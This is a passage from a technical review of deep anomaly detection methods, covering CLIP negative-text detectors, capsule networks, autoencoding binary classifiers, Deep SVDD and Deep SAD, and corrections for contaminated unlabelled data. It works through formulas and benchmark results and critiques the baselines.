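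Vision-language models such as CLIP offer a different remedy. CLIP measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Recent detectors give it the names of the user's classes, along with "negative" texts that name things outside those classes. Suppose the classes are "dog" and "cat", and a photograph of an aeroplane matches them with logits of 5 and 3. Softmax over those two gives "dog" 88%. If the detector adds the word "aeroplane", which matches with a logit of 8, the combined share of "dog" and "cat" drops from 100% to about 5%.

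This partly answers Li and colleagues' objection, because the probability no longer has to go to a known class. They tried something similar by giving an ordinary classifier an extra class for "anything else". Its normal classes were keyboards and porcupines, and its examples of other things were cups and skyscrapers. It flagged bottles and cans but often missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Negative texts can cover far more kinds of object, since adding one takes only a word.

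*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for such a detector on the OpenOOD test sets. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its AUROC was 1.000 for MNIST digits and 0.918 for CIFAR-100. With ImageNet-1K as the normal data, its AUROC was 0.967 for textures but 0.842 for NINCO, a hand-checked set of objects that ImageNet's classes don't include. The detector's FPR95 on NINCO was 61%.

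Objects similar to the known classes therefore remain hard for CLIP too. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that its own CLIP-based detector beat every other method it tested on far-OOD images, but detectors built on classifiers trained on all of ImageNet were typically stronger on near-OOD images. Negative texts also require a word for the anomaly, or for something like it, which is easy to find for an aeroplane among cats and dogs but harder for an unfamiliar mark on an X-ray.

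## What do capsule networks add to anomaly detection?

Unlike a softmax classifier, a capsule network scores each class separately, so one trained on digits can in principle give a letter A low scores for all ten. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) introduced CapsNet, the version most capsule detectors build on, in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. They designed it to recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts, not to detect anomalies.

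### A vector instead of a number

An ordinary unit in a neural network outputs one number, while a capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a particular thing, such as a 7 or one stroke of a 7, is in the image. Its direction encodes the thing's pose, which includes properties such as position, size and slant. An upright 7 and a slanted 7 should therefore produce vectors of about the same length that point in different directions.

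A probability can't exceed 1, but a capsule's total input, s, can have any length. The "squash" function shortens it without changing its direction:

v = (|s|² / (1 + |s|²)) · (s / |s|)

An input of length 0.5 becomes an output of length 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and an input of length 3 becomes 9/10 = 0.9. Short inputs shrink towards zero, and long ones end up just below 1.

The MNIST version of CapsNet starts with a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image to find local features. A second convolutional layer produces 1,152 "primary" capsules of eight numbers each. These feed into ten digit capsules of 16 numbers each, one for each class.

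### Routing by agreement

Each primary capsule i makes a prediction, or "vote", for each digit capsule j by multiplying its output uᵢ by a learned matrix:

û_{j|i} = W_{ij} uᵢ

A vote is a prediction of the whole digit's pose based on the pose of one part. For example, the position and tilt of a horizontal stroke suggest where the rest of a 7 should be. If the votes from several parts are similar, those parts probably belong to the same digit.

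The network then decides how much weight each vote should get. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey of the field, lists the steps:

1. Set a routing value b_{ij} to zero for every pair of primary and digit capsules.
2. For each primary capsule, apply a softmax to its routing values. This gives weights c_{ij} that add up to one across the digit capsules.
3. For each digit capsule, add up the weighted votes, s_j = Σᵢ c_{ij} û_{j|i}, and squash the result to get v_j.
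4. Add the dot product û_{j|i} · v_j to b_{ij}. This is large when the vote points the same way as the digit capsule's output.
5. Repeat from step 2. Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds.

Suppose there are two primary capsules and two digit capsules, one for 7 and one for 4. Both primary capsules vote (1, 0) for the 7. For the 4, one votes (0, 1) and the other (0, −1). All the weights start at 0.5, so the total input to the 7 capsule is (1, 0), which the squashing function shrinks to a length of 0.5. The votes for the 4 cancel out. Step 4 adds 0.5 to the routing values for the 7 and nothing to those for the 4, which raises the weights for the 7 to 0.62. The 7 capsule's length then grows to 0.61 in the second round and 0.69 in the third, while the 4 capsule's length stays at zero.

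This mechanism could help detect anomalies that consist of normal parts in an abnormal arrangement, which autoencoders sometimes reconstruct well. In a capsule network, the parts' votes should conflict, so every digit capsule should output a short vector.

### The margin loss and the decoder

CapsNet's main training loss, the margin loss, has a separate term for each class k:

L_k = T_k · max(0, 0.9 − |v_k|)² + 0.5 · (1 − T_k) · max(0, |v_k| − 0.1)²

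T_k is 1 if the image contains digit k and 0 otherwise. If the correct capsule has length 0.7, it adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss. A wrong capsule of length 0.3 adds half as much, 0.02. The loss is zero when the correct capsule's length is at least 0.9 and every other capsule's is at most 0.1.

This loss doesn't require the lengths to add up to one, so an image of two overlapping digits can produce two long capsules. Sabour and colleagues tested this on overlapping pairs of MNIST digits, and CapsNet's error rate was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network.

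The lengths can also all be low, as anomaly detection requires. But the loss is computed only on the training images, so it doesn't ensure that a letter A will produce short capsules. An ordinary network can also score each class separately if it applies a sigmoid to each output instead of a softmax to all of them, as Sabour and colleagues' comparison network did for the overlapping digits.

CapsNet also has a decoder, which reconstructs the image from a single digit capsule. During training, the decoder receives the correct digit's vector, with all the others set to zero. The total loss is the margin loss plus the squared reconstruction error, which is multiplied by 0.0005 so that it doesn't dominate. The reconstruction term encourages each digit capsule to encode details such as stroke thickness. The decoder also makes CapsNet a kind of autoencoder, so its reconstruction error can serve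 as an anomaly score.

### Leaving out a class

Li, Kiringa and colleagues tested both possible scores in *Exploring Deep Anomaly Detection Methods Based on Capsule Net* (July 2019). They trained CapsNet on nine of the ten MNIST digits, with class labels, and used the missing digit as the anomaly.

Their first score is the length of the longest digit capsule, with a short one suggesting an anomaly. The second is the normalised reconstruction error,

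|x − x′|² / |x|,

where x is the image and x′ is the network's version of it. Dividing by |x| keeps the score from favouring digits with little ink. If one digit has 64 fully white pixels and another has 256, their lengths |x| are 8 and 16, so the same squared error counts twice as much for the thinner digit.

With 2 as the missing digit, capsule length had an AUROC of 0.984 and reconstruction error had 0.970. With 9 missing, the AUROC of reconstruction error was 0.12 lower than that of capsule length. The decoder redrew most of the 9s as 4s, which look similar enough to leave little error, while it redrew the 2s as a variety of digits, including 1, 3, 6 and 7. Capsule length could still detect many of the 9s, presumably because they produced a shorter "4" capsule than a real 4 would.

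On FashionMNIST, reconstruction error did better than capsule length when the missing class was sandals, trainers or ankle boots. The network might confidently classify a trainer as a sandal or an ankle boot, which gives a long capsule, but the redrawn shoe differs from the original in its details. Capsule length did better for tops. Someone who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like therefore can't tell which score to use.

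Li, Kiringa and colleagues compared five methods on MNIST, and capsule length was the most consistent. Three of the others were a VAE, a deep belief net (an older generative network), and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data and was applied to features from a convolutional network.

Results were much weaker on Small-NORB, even though its photographs of toys, taken from different angles and in different lighting, should suit a network designed to handle changes of pose. With animals or cars as the missing class, capsule length did reasonably well, but reconstruction error and the three other methods were close to chance. With trucks, only the two capsule scores did better than chance. With planes, reconstruction error and the VAE were best.

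This comparison doesn't show that capsules were responsible for the good results. CapsNet was trained with class labels, while the VAE and the deep belief net were not. The convolutional network used the labels but was much smaller, with 32 and 64 filters in its two layers where CapsNet has 256 in each. Li, Kiringa and colleagues didn't include the most informative comparison, which would have been with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier of similar size.

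### Training with a few labelled anomalies

Two months later, Piciarelli and colleagues used CapsNet for a different problem. They trained it on one normal class and a small share of labelled anomalies from the other classes, either 10% or 1%, and replaced the ten digit capsules with two, one for "normal" and one for "anomaly".

A standard CapsNet flags an image as anomalous if its anomaly capsule, z_a, is longer than its normal capsule, z_n. Because the network had so few anomalies to train on, this rule missed many of them. On normal images, the normal capsule had a length near 1 and the anomaly capsule a length near 0. On anomalies, the two lengths were closer together, but the normal capsule was often still longer. Piciarelli and colleagues give the example of a normal capsule of length 0.8 and an anomaly capsule of length 0.6. The standard rule classifies this image as normal, even though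 a gap of only 0.2 is a strong sign of an anomaly.

Their anomaly score is

|z_a| − |z_n| + r,

where r is the reconstruction error. They trained the decoder only on normal images, so that it would redraw anomalies badly. A logistic regression on the training scores then sets the threshold, which was −0.09 in one run with 10% anomalies. In the example, the capsule lengths contribute −0.2, so any reconstruction error above 0.11 would be enough to flag the image.

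Piciarelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with each class in turn as the normal one. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten characters from old Japanese texts. These are the average accuracies:

| Dataset | Method | 10% anomalies in training | 1% anomalies in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard CapsNet | 95.72% | 51.44% |
| MNIST | Modified score | 98.84% | 96.46% |
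| FashionMNIST | Modified score | 94.01% | 89.95% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | Modified score | 93.44% | 86.63% |

The modified score worked well on MNIST with 1% anomalies, where the standard rule failed. Some classes were much harder than others. With shirts as the normal class, accuracy was 84.44% with 10% anomalies and 77.32% with 1%. With ankle boots, it was 97.83% and 96.15%.

Much of the improvement may come from moving the threshold. The standard rule in effect keeps it at zero, even though the scarcity of anomalies has shifted all the scores towards "normal". The same capsule lengths might have worked well with a better threshold, but this can't be determined from accuracy alone, which depends on both how well a score ranks the images and where the threshold lies. Piciarelli and colleagues did get a better ROC curve by adding the reconstruction error to the difference in length than by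 using either alone.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the test sets are imbalanced, although Piciarelli and colleagues say otherwise. They report testing on the whole test set, which in each case has ten classes of about equal size, so with one class as normal, about 90% of the images are anomalies. A detector that flagged every image would be about 90% accurate, slightly better than the modified score on FashionMNIST with 1% anomalies and clearly better than that score on Kuzushiji-MNIST.

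They may instead have balanced the test data or averaged the accuracies for the two groups, since they describe 51.44% as close to a random guess. If the standard CapsNet accepted every normal image, 51.44% accuracy means it caught about 46% of anomalies on the whole test set, but only 3% on a balanced one.

The experiment also did not test unknown anomalies. An MNIST digit has about 6,000 training images, so 1% is around 60 anomalies, or six or seven from each of the other nine digits. Every kind of anomaly in the test set had therefore appeared in training with a label. The task was easier in this respect than the one set by Li, Kiringa and colleagues, whose network had never seen the missing digit. The results show that a capsule network can learn to recognise rare anomalies from a few examples, which is useful if a factory already has photographs of each kind of fault.

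In *Anomaly Detection using Capsule Networks for High-dimensional Datasets*, Singh and Hemachandra (2021) ran a similar experiment on MNIST, with about one anomaly for every ten normal images in both training and testing. The anomalies in both sets again came from the same nine digits. Their two-capsule network had AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999, depending on the normal digit. An ordinary deep network trained on the same labels had AUROCs between 0.988 and 0.999, which left little room for capsules to improve on it.

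The gap was wider when a threshold was applied. With 8 as the normal digit, the capsule network had an AUROC of 0.996 and the ordinary network 0.992, but the capsule network caught 89% of anomalies and the ordinary network only 62%, both with a precision of 1.00. The ordinary network ranked the images almost as well, so a lower threshold would probably have closed much of this gap. Singh and Hemachandra didn't compare their network with a convolutional one, so even the small difference in AUROC might come from CapsNet's convolutional layers.

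### Is it the capsules that help?

*Conditional Variational Capsule Network for Open Set Recognition* (Guo, Camporese and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct attempt to measure what capsules contribute. In open-set recognition, a classifier must recognise its known classes and flag images from classes missing from its training data.

One method puts a capsule layer on top of a ResNet, a standard deep convolutional network. As in a VAE, the capsules describe a probability distribution instead of a single point. Each class has its own target distribution. Training pulls the capsules for an image towards the target for its class and pushes the other targets away. The method labels an image unknown if its capsules are far from every target.

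With six known and four unknown classes, the capsule network's AUROC was 0.992 on MNIST, 0.956 on the SVHN house numbers and 0.835 on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, it was 0.715. All four figures were higher than those Guo and colleagues list for earlier methods. The softmax baseline, for example, scored 0.677 on CIFAR-10 and 0.577 on TinyImageNet.

They then removed parts of the network to see which ones mattered. The known classes were now all ten house-number digits, and the unknown images came from CIFAR-100. These are the AUROCs with the most unknown classes:

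| Network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Capsules with routing, after one convolutional layer | 0.781 |
| ResNet-20 with an ordinary final layer | 0.606 |
| ResNet-20 with capsules, no routing | 0.950 |
| ResNet-20 with capsules and routing | 0.955 |

Routing by agreement, the defining feature of CapsNet, added only 0.005. The capsule layer itself seems to have added 0.344, a gain that Guo and colleagues attribute mainly to the matrices that convert a part's pose into the pose of the whole.

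However, 0.606 is suspiciously low for the ordinary layer. In the main comparison, softmax scored 0.886 at detecting house-number digits missing from training, which ought to be harder than detecting photographs of animals and vehicles. The training method may explain the low score. Even the capsule network's AUROC dropped to 0.527 with settings that let the targets for different classes overlap. Guo and colleagues chose their settings by testing the capsule version on CIFAR-100, and the ordinary layer might have done better with different settings.

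The earlier methods may also have been weak baselines. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied changes to the training images and softer labels, and used its largest logit as the score. This set new records on four of the six standard open-set benchmarks, the same family of tests that Guo and colleagues used. They also found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for unknown ones, although Krumpl and colleagues later found that this link breaks down among the most accurate ImageNet networks. A new design may therefore beat an old softmax baseline just because it is a better-trained classifier.

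Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, compared the two kinds of network component by component. They tested robustness to rotated, stretched and overlapping digits, among other things, but not anomaly detection. They found that routing and the pose matrices could both make CapsNet less robust, though other components helped, and that a simple convolutional network could be more robust than CapsNet. The finding on pose matrices seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' explanation, although a component could help detect new classes and still make the network worse at recognising distorted digits.

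### Why capsules remained small

The evidence for capsule detectors comes mostly from small, simple images. MNIST, FashionMNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST all consist of 28 × 28 greyscale images, each showing a single object on a plain background. Plain backgrounds suit CapsNet. Sabour and colleagues report that capsules tend to account for everything in an image, so they perform worse when backgrounds vary, as in CIFAR-10. Li, Kiringa and colleagues list the same weakness as a limitation of their own detector. A photograph from a factory or a hospital usually contains far more detail unrelated to the anomaly than these images do.

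In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) argue that capsule networks have a more fundamental problem than backgrounds. They trained 121 versions of CapsNet and checked whether the capsules behaved as the theory requires. In theory, a capsule becomes active when the part it represents is in the image, and routing then connects it to the whole that the part belongs to.

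Mitterreiter and colleagues studied a network with five capsule layers, trained on handwritten digits. All 16 capsules in the first layer were active for practically every image, so their lengths carried little information about which parts were present. Routing in the second and third layers was almost the same for every image. When the researchers rotated or stretched a digit, both the lengths and the directions of the inner capsules changed. These results weaken the argument that an abnormal arrangement of parts should be detectable from conflicting votes.

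Many inner capsules also became "dead", with almost no output for any image. By the fourth layer, 63% were dead. The cause is that the gradient, which training uses to adjust each parameter, vanishes. The gradient for a capsule's weights is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient for its output is proportional to its weights, so once both are close to zero, neither can recover. Networks that gave every vote the same fixed weight did not have this problem and classified images more accurately.

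The final layer doesn't have dead capsules, because the margin loss acts on it directly. The original CapsNet has only one routing step, from the primary capsules to the final ones, so dead capsules don't account for the 2019 results. But they make it hard to build a deeper network for more complicated images. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, the best capsule network had reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 91% for the best networks of other kinds.

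Later capsule detectors tend to use capsules as one component among several. *Hybridization of Capsule and LSTM Networks for unsupervised anomaly detection* (2022) combines them with an LSTM, a network for sequences, in an autoencoder for sensor readings from drones and other machines. The combined network detected anomalies better than a standard LSTM autoencoder. The capsules seemed to help most during training, which was faster and less prone to overfitting. Giving each sensor its own input branch also improved detection.

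Work on capsule detectors appears to have become scarce since then. One recent example, *CL-CaGAN* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), detects unusual pixels in hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow bands of light at each point. An autoencoder reconstructs the normal background, and a capsule network learns to tell these reconstructions from real data, which pushes the autoencoder to produce more realistic backgrounds. The anomaly score is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the capsules affect detection only through the autoencoder's training.

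## Can a detector learn from known anomalies and still catch unknown ones?

The capsule networks trained on labelled anomalies were tested only on kinds of anomaly they had seen in training. A malware filter will eventually have to handle a kind of malware that nobody has labelled. A two-way classifier may miss it, because the classifier has learned only how normal data differ from the known anomalies. A detector trained only on normal data can catch the new kind, but it doesn't use the labels, so it keeps missing known anomalies that look almost normal.

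*Autoencoding Binary Classifiers for Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yamanaka, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) shows both failures with points in a plane. The normal points form a half-circle, and the known anomalies form a second half-circle that interlocks with it from below. The unknown anomalies are a cluster around (−3, 3), far away on the other side of the normal points. A classifier network separated the two half-circles with an AUROC of 0.972, but its AUROC for the unknown cluster was 0.000. The cluster lies on the normal side of the classifier's boundary and further from it than the normal points do, so the classifier scored the cluster as more normal than those points. An autoencoder detected the cluster perfectly but reached only 0.859 on the known anomalies. The paper's own method, described below, scored 0.965 on the known anomalies and 1.000 on the unknown ones.

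### Training an autoencoder to fail

One way to use the labels is to train an autoencoder to reconstruct normal data well and known anomalies badly. In *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network Using Negative Learning*, Munawar, Vinayavekhin and De Magistris (2017) alternated one pass through the normal data to lower the reconstruction error with one or more passes through the anomalies to raise it.

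They tried this on MNIST with 3s and 5s as the anomalies. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the other eight digits reproduced 3s and 5s fairly accurately. The new training made the network turn them into the nearest normal shapes, though the network could still reproduce 8s and 6s, which share many of the same strokes. The training also worked with only 1,000 anomalies and about 50,000 normal images, when they made five passes through the anomalies for each pass through the normal data.

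The network also failed to reproduce random shapes it had never seen, while the ordinary autoencoder copied them. Munawar and colleagues conclude that a developer doesn't need to know what every anomaly looks like. But random shapes are only one kind of unknown anomaly, and they look very little like digits. In a second experiment, the normal data were patches of road surface and the anomalies were 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. The AUROC rose from about 0.875 to 0.96, but the test anomalies came from the same set of photographs as the training ones, so this experiment tested known anomalies.

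Yamanaka and colleagues write the method as a single loss, L(x) for a normal input and −L(x) for an anomaly, where L is the reconstruction error. The anomaly term has no lower limit. Suppose the average error is 1 on normal inputs and 10 on anomalies, a difference of −9. If the errors rise to 5 and 100, the difference becomes −95. This counts as a large improvement in training, even though the error on normal inputs is now five times as large.

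With the half-circles, the error on normal points grew as training went on, because the network could lower the loss more by reconstructing anomalies worse than by reconstructing normal points better. Munawar and colleagues had warned that the two kinds of training need to be balanced. Their digit network also used sigmoid functions, which limit how large the error can get and may have prevented the same problem.

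### Turning the error into a probability

Yamanaka and colleagues' autoencoding binary classifier (ABC) has the same structure as an autoencoder but a different loss. It converts the reconstruction error, which is never negative, into a probability:

p(normal | x) = exp(−L(x))

p(anomaly | x) = 1 − exp(−L(x))

A perfect reconstruction gives a probability of 1 that the input is normal, and a very bad one gives a probability near 0. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, as it would for any classifier. For a normal input this is

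−log exp(−L) = L,

which is the ordinary autoencoder loss. For a known anomaly it is

−log(1 − exp(−L)).

If the training data contain no anomalies, only the first loss applies and ABC is just an autoencoder.

The derivative of the anomaly loss with respect to the error L is −1/(exp(L) − 1). It is negative, so training pushes the error on an anomaly up, with a strength equal to the derivative's magnitude. For a normal input, training pushes the error down with a constant strength of 1.

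| Reconstruction error L | p(normal) | Loss if the input is an anomaly | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 2.35 | 9.51 |
| 0.69 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The loss therefore pushes strongly to increase the reconstruction error of an anomaly that the network reproduces well, and this push weakens as the error grows. In the earlier example, raising the anomalies' error from 10 to 100 would lower the ABC loss by less than 0.0001, while raising the normal error from 1 to 5 would add 4, so the two changes together would increase the loss that training minimizes.

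The anomaly loss can't go below zero, but it grows without limit as L approaches zero. The lower bound keeps training stable because it stops training from gaining more and more by making reconstructions worse. Yamanaka and colleagues also credit an upper bound, which this loss doesn't have.

They also suggest flagging an input when its probability of being an anomaly exceeds 0.5, which happens at L = log 2, or about 0.69. But L is the length of the difference between the image and its reconstruction, so it tends to grow with the number of pixels, and a fixed threshold becomes stricter for larger images. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, an error of 0.69 means a typical difference of about 0.025 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so a typical difference of 0.1 per value gives L = 5.5, and ABC would assign a 99.6% probability of being an anomaly even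 if the photograph were normal.

The AUROC isn't affected, but someone who needs decisions would do better to set the threshold with held-out normal data. The scale of L also matters during training, because at L = 5.5 the push is only 0.004 and a labelled anomaly has hardly any influence.

In *Novel Applications for VAE-based Anomaly Detection Systems* (2022), Bergamin, Carraro and colleagues extended ABC to variational autoencoders and made the push adjustable. They multiplied the error in the anomaly loss by a constant γ, giving −log(1 − exp(−γL)). At L = 3, lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 raises the push from 0.05 to 0.29. They wanted to stop a generative model from producing unwanted images, such as a particular digit, and did not use the model to detect anomalies.

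### Cars, trucks and dogs

Yamanaka and colleagues tested ABC on three real datasets:

- **CIFAR-10:** cars were normal, trucks were known anomalies and dogs were unknown anomalies.
- **MNIST:** the odd digits were normal, 0, 2, 6 and 8 were known anomalies, and 4 was unknown.
- **KDD'99 (network connections):** one type of flooding attack was known, and attempts to gain remote access were unknown.

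These are the AUROCs, with Munawar and colleagues' method in the form of the single loss above:

| Method | MNIST, known | MNIST, unknown | KDD'99, known | KDD'99, unknown | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.998 | 0.835 | 1.000 | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.793 |
| Munawar and colleagues | 0.972 | 0.630 | 0.999 | 0.781 | 0.658 | 0.624 |
| Classifier network | 0.998 | 0.758 | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.780 | 0.613 |
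| Autoencoder | 0.968 | 0.892 | 0.998 | 0.841 | 0.534 | 0.465 |

The largest gain was on CIFAR-10. The autoencoder was slightly worse than chance at detecting dogs because it reconstructed them about as well as cars. Training ABC with trucks as labelled anomalies raised the AUROC for dogs to 0.793, although its training data contained no dogs. This may be because an autoencoder trained on cars learns to reconstruct photographs in general, and training with labelled trucks discourages that.

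Training on labeled anomalies can make a detector worse at catching unknown ones, as it did on MNIST. ABC's AUROC for 4s was 0.835, compared with 0.892 for the plain autoencoder. Adding noise to the inputs during training raised ABC's AUROC to 0.856, which was still lower than the autoencoder's.

The results also support the explanation of why the older loss is unstable. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for trucks had a standard deviation of 0.123, compared with 0.008 for ABC.

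The classifier was a weak baseline on photographs because it had three fully connected layers and no convolutional ones. A convolutional network would probably separate cars from trucks much better than 0.780. ABC had no convolutional layers either, so it might also have done better with them. Each dataset also had only one choice of unknown anomaly. Dogs look very different from cars, and the result might have been different with buses.

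These results also don't show that ABC can learn from a few anomalies, because it was trained on thousands. The CIFAR-10 training set had 5,000 cars and 5,000 trucks. MNIST had 17,791 normal digits and 13,797 known anomalies, and KDD'99 had 87,721 normal connections and 47,869 attacks.

Yamanaka and colleagues reduced the number of known anomalies in only one test, on MNIST. ABC's AUROC stayed high as the number fell, while the other supervised methods got much worse, including RUSBoost, which evens out the classes by discarding some examples of the larger one. But MNIST is a favourable dataset for this test, because ABC behaves much like an autoencoder when there are few anomalies, and an autoencoder already scored 0.968 on the known digits. An autoencoder scored only 0.534 on CIFAR-10, so behaving like one would have helped ABC much less there.

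### Pulling normal data towards a point

The same idea works without a decoder. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced deep support vector data description, or Deep SVDD. It trains an encoder φ to map normal inputs as close as possible to a fixed point c. The loss is the average squared distance,

(1/n) Σᵢ |φ(xᵢ) − c|²,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The anomaly score of a new input is its own squared distance from c. If training succeeds, normal inputs land in a small ball around c, called a hypersphere when it has many dimensions, and anomalies land outside it.

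This loss has a useless solution in which the network maps every input to c, so the distance is zero for normal inputs and anomalies alike. Ruff and colleagues call this "hypersphere collapse" and prove that some common network components make it easy. For example, if the last layer multiplies its input by zero and adds a constant equal to c, the output is always c. They therefore remove the added constants from the whole network.

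They also rule out functions such as the sigmoid, because a large enough weight can hold its output near 1 for every input, which acts as a constant in the next layer. They fix c before training, because training could otherwise set c and all the weights to zero. To choose c, they pretrain the encoder as part of an autoencoder and then take the average code of the normal data.

Tested with each class in turn as the normal one, Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of 0.948 on MNIST, compared with about 0.90 for an autoencoder with the same encoder design. On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD averaged 0.648 and the autoencoder 0.594. With birds as the normal class, Deep SVDD scored 0.508, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

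A year later, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, added labelled anomalies. Their method, Deep SAD, keeps the squared distance as the loss for normal and unlabelled inputs. For a known anomaly, the loss is the inverse,

1 / |φ(x) − c|².

A known anomaly at a squared distance of 0.1 from c has a loss of 10, and one at a squared distance of 3 has a loss of 0.33. As with ABC, the loss can't go below zero and the push fades with distance, though more slowly than ABC's. At a squared distance of 10 the push is 0.01, while ABC's push at an error of 10 is about 0.00005. Ruff and colleagues first tried the negative squared distance, which has the same fault as Munawar and colleagues' loss, and training diverged.

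Deep SAD pushes known anomalies away from the centre c but not towards any other point, so they don't have to resemble each other. A classifier tends to treat anomalies as a class of similar examples, even though two machine faults may have nothing in common except that neither is normal. On CIFAR-10, labelled anomalies from one class raised the average AUROC from 0.609 to as much as 0.819 in tests that included all nine anomaly classes.

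Researchers still use Deep SVDD and Deep SAD. *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026) applies Deep SAD to electrical arcs between trains and overhead wires. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) presents a statistical test for inputs that the detector has flagged. The test has to account for how those inputs were selected, since a detector picks out the inputs with the most extreme scores even when nothing is wrong. The same test works for Deep SAD, because after training both methods compute the score in the same way.

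### Two places for the codes

Deep SAD inherits Deep SVDD's restrictions on network design. Labelled anomalies make collapse less likely, because an anomaly mapped exactly to c would have an infinite loss. But Daniel, Kurutach and Tamar (2019) point out in *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that nobody has shown how many anomalies are enough to prevent it. They instead use a variational autoencoder, which doesn't need these restrictions.

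One of their two versions keeps the VAE's usual bell-shaped distribution for the codes of normal inputs and pulls the codes of known anomalies towards a second distribution with a different centre. After training, the score depends only on how well an input fits the distribution for normal inputs, so an unknown anomaly can be detected even if its code is far from those of the known anomalies.

The other version directly lowers the likelihood of known anomalies. Lowering the VAE's usual lower bound wouldn't guarantee that the likelihood itself falls, so Daniel and colleagues minimize an upper bound for the anomalies instead.

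In both versions, the anomalies change only the encoder, because learning to reconstruct anomalies badly could make the decoder worse at reconstructing normal data. This precaution raised the first version's AUROC on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 0.739 to 0.745. Giving the anomalies a separate encoder, instead of sharing one with the normal data, had a much larger effect, lowering the AUROC to 0.500, presumably because there were too few anomalies to train that encoder.

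With the largest share of labelled anomalies, 20%, the first version scored 0.828 on CIFAR-10 and Deep SAD scored 0.819. The gap was wider on a set of cat and dog photographs, where they scored 0.782 and 0.672. Part of the advantage comes from averaging five networks. In the CIFAR-10 test with the fewest labels, a single network scored 0.723, about the same as Deep SAD's 0.726. Daniel and colleagues report that averaging several Deep SAD networks helped little, perhaps because each network has its own centre and its own scale of distances.

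For the cats and dogs, learning to recognise which geometric transformation had been applied to an image helped more than labels did. An earlier method that did this scored 0.888 without any labelled anomalies.

### Anomalies hidden in the unlabelled data

ABC and Deep SAD often have to treat unlabelled data as normal. If those data contain anomalies, training raises the anomaly score of, for example, a scratched part that someone has labelled as defective, while lowering the score of a similar part that nobody has checked.

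Ruff and colleagues measured how contamination affects Deep SAD by hiding anomalies from all nine classes in the unlabelled data. On FashionMNIST, its average AUROC fell from 0.905 with clean data to 0.815 with 5% contamination and 0.748 with 20%. An isolation forest, an older method that uses no labels and looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, still scored 0.884 at 20% contamination.

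Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data*, correct for the hidden anomalies without having to find them. They assume that a share α of the unlabelled data consists of anomalies like the labelled ones. The average loss over the unlabelled data, with every input treated as normal, is then a mixture:

average(unlabelled) = α · average(anomalies) + (1 − α) · average(normal).

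The labelled anomalies give an estimate of the first term on the right, and subtracting it leaves the part due to normal data. For example, suppose α is 0.1 and the average reconstruction error is 1.4 on the unlabelled data and 5 on the labelled anomalies. The normal part is 1.4 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.9. The share of normal inputs is also 0.9, so the average error for normal data is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1.0, even though no input has been labelled normal.

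The full training loss is

α · A⁺ + |U⁻ − α · A⁻|,

where A⁺ is the average loss of the labelled anomalies when treated as anomalies, A⁻ is their average loss when treated as normal, and U⁻ is the average loss of the unlabelled data when treated as normal. The method works with either ABC's losses or Deep SAD's.

With ABC's losses, the subtracted term is −αL for each labelled anomaly. This is Munawar and colleagues' term at reduced strength, so its push stays constant. It also brings back the old problem, because a network can raise the error of the labelled anomalies faster than that of the hidden ones. The estimate of the normal part then becomes negative, which a real average error can't be. Takahashi and colleagues found that it often headed towards minus infinity. The absolute value prevents this because training pushes the estimate back up once it drops below zero.

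For their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used one class as normal, one as an unknown anomaly and the other eight as known anomalies. The training set had 4,500 normal images, 250 labelled anomalies and 250 hidden ones. These are the average AUROCs:

| Method | MNIST, known | MNIST, unknown | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.843 | 0.981 | 0.573 | 0.497 |
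| ABC | 0.852 | 0.980 | 0.572 | 0.497 |
| ABC with correction | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.695 | 0.639 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.694 | 0.724 |
| Deep SAD | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.716 | 0.735 |
| Deep SAD with correction | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.796 | 0.811 |

ABC performs much like a plain autoencoder here, unlike in the 2019 results. Takahashi and colleagues attribute this to the hidden anomalies, which weaken the effect of the labels. The fading push may also contribute, since the corrected version does much better with a constant push. ABC also had only 250 labelled anomalies here, compared with 5,000 on CIFAR-10 in 2019.

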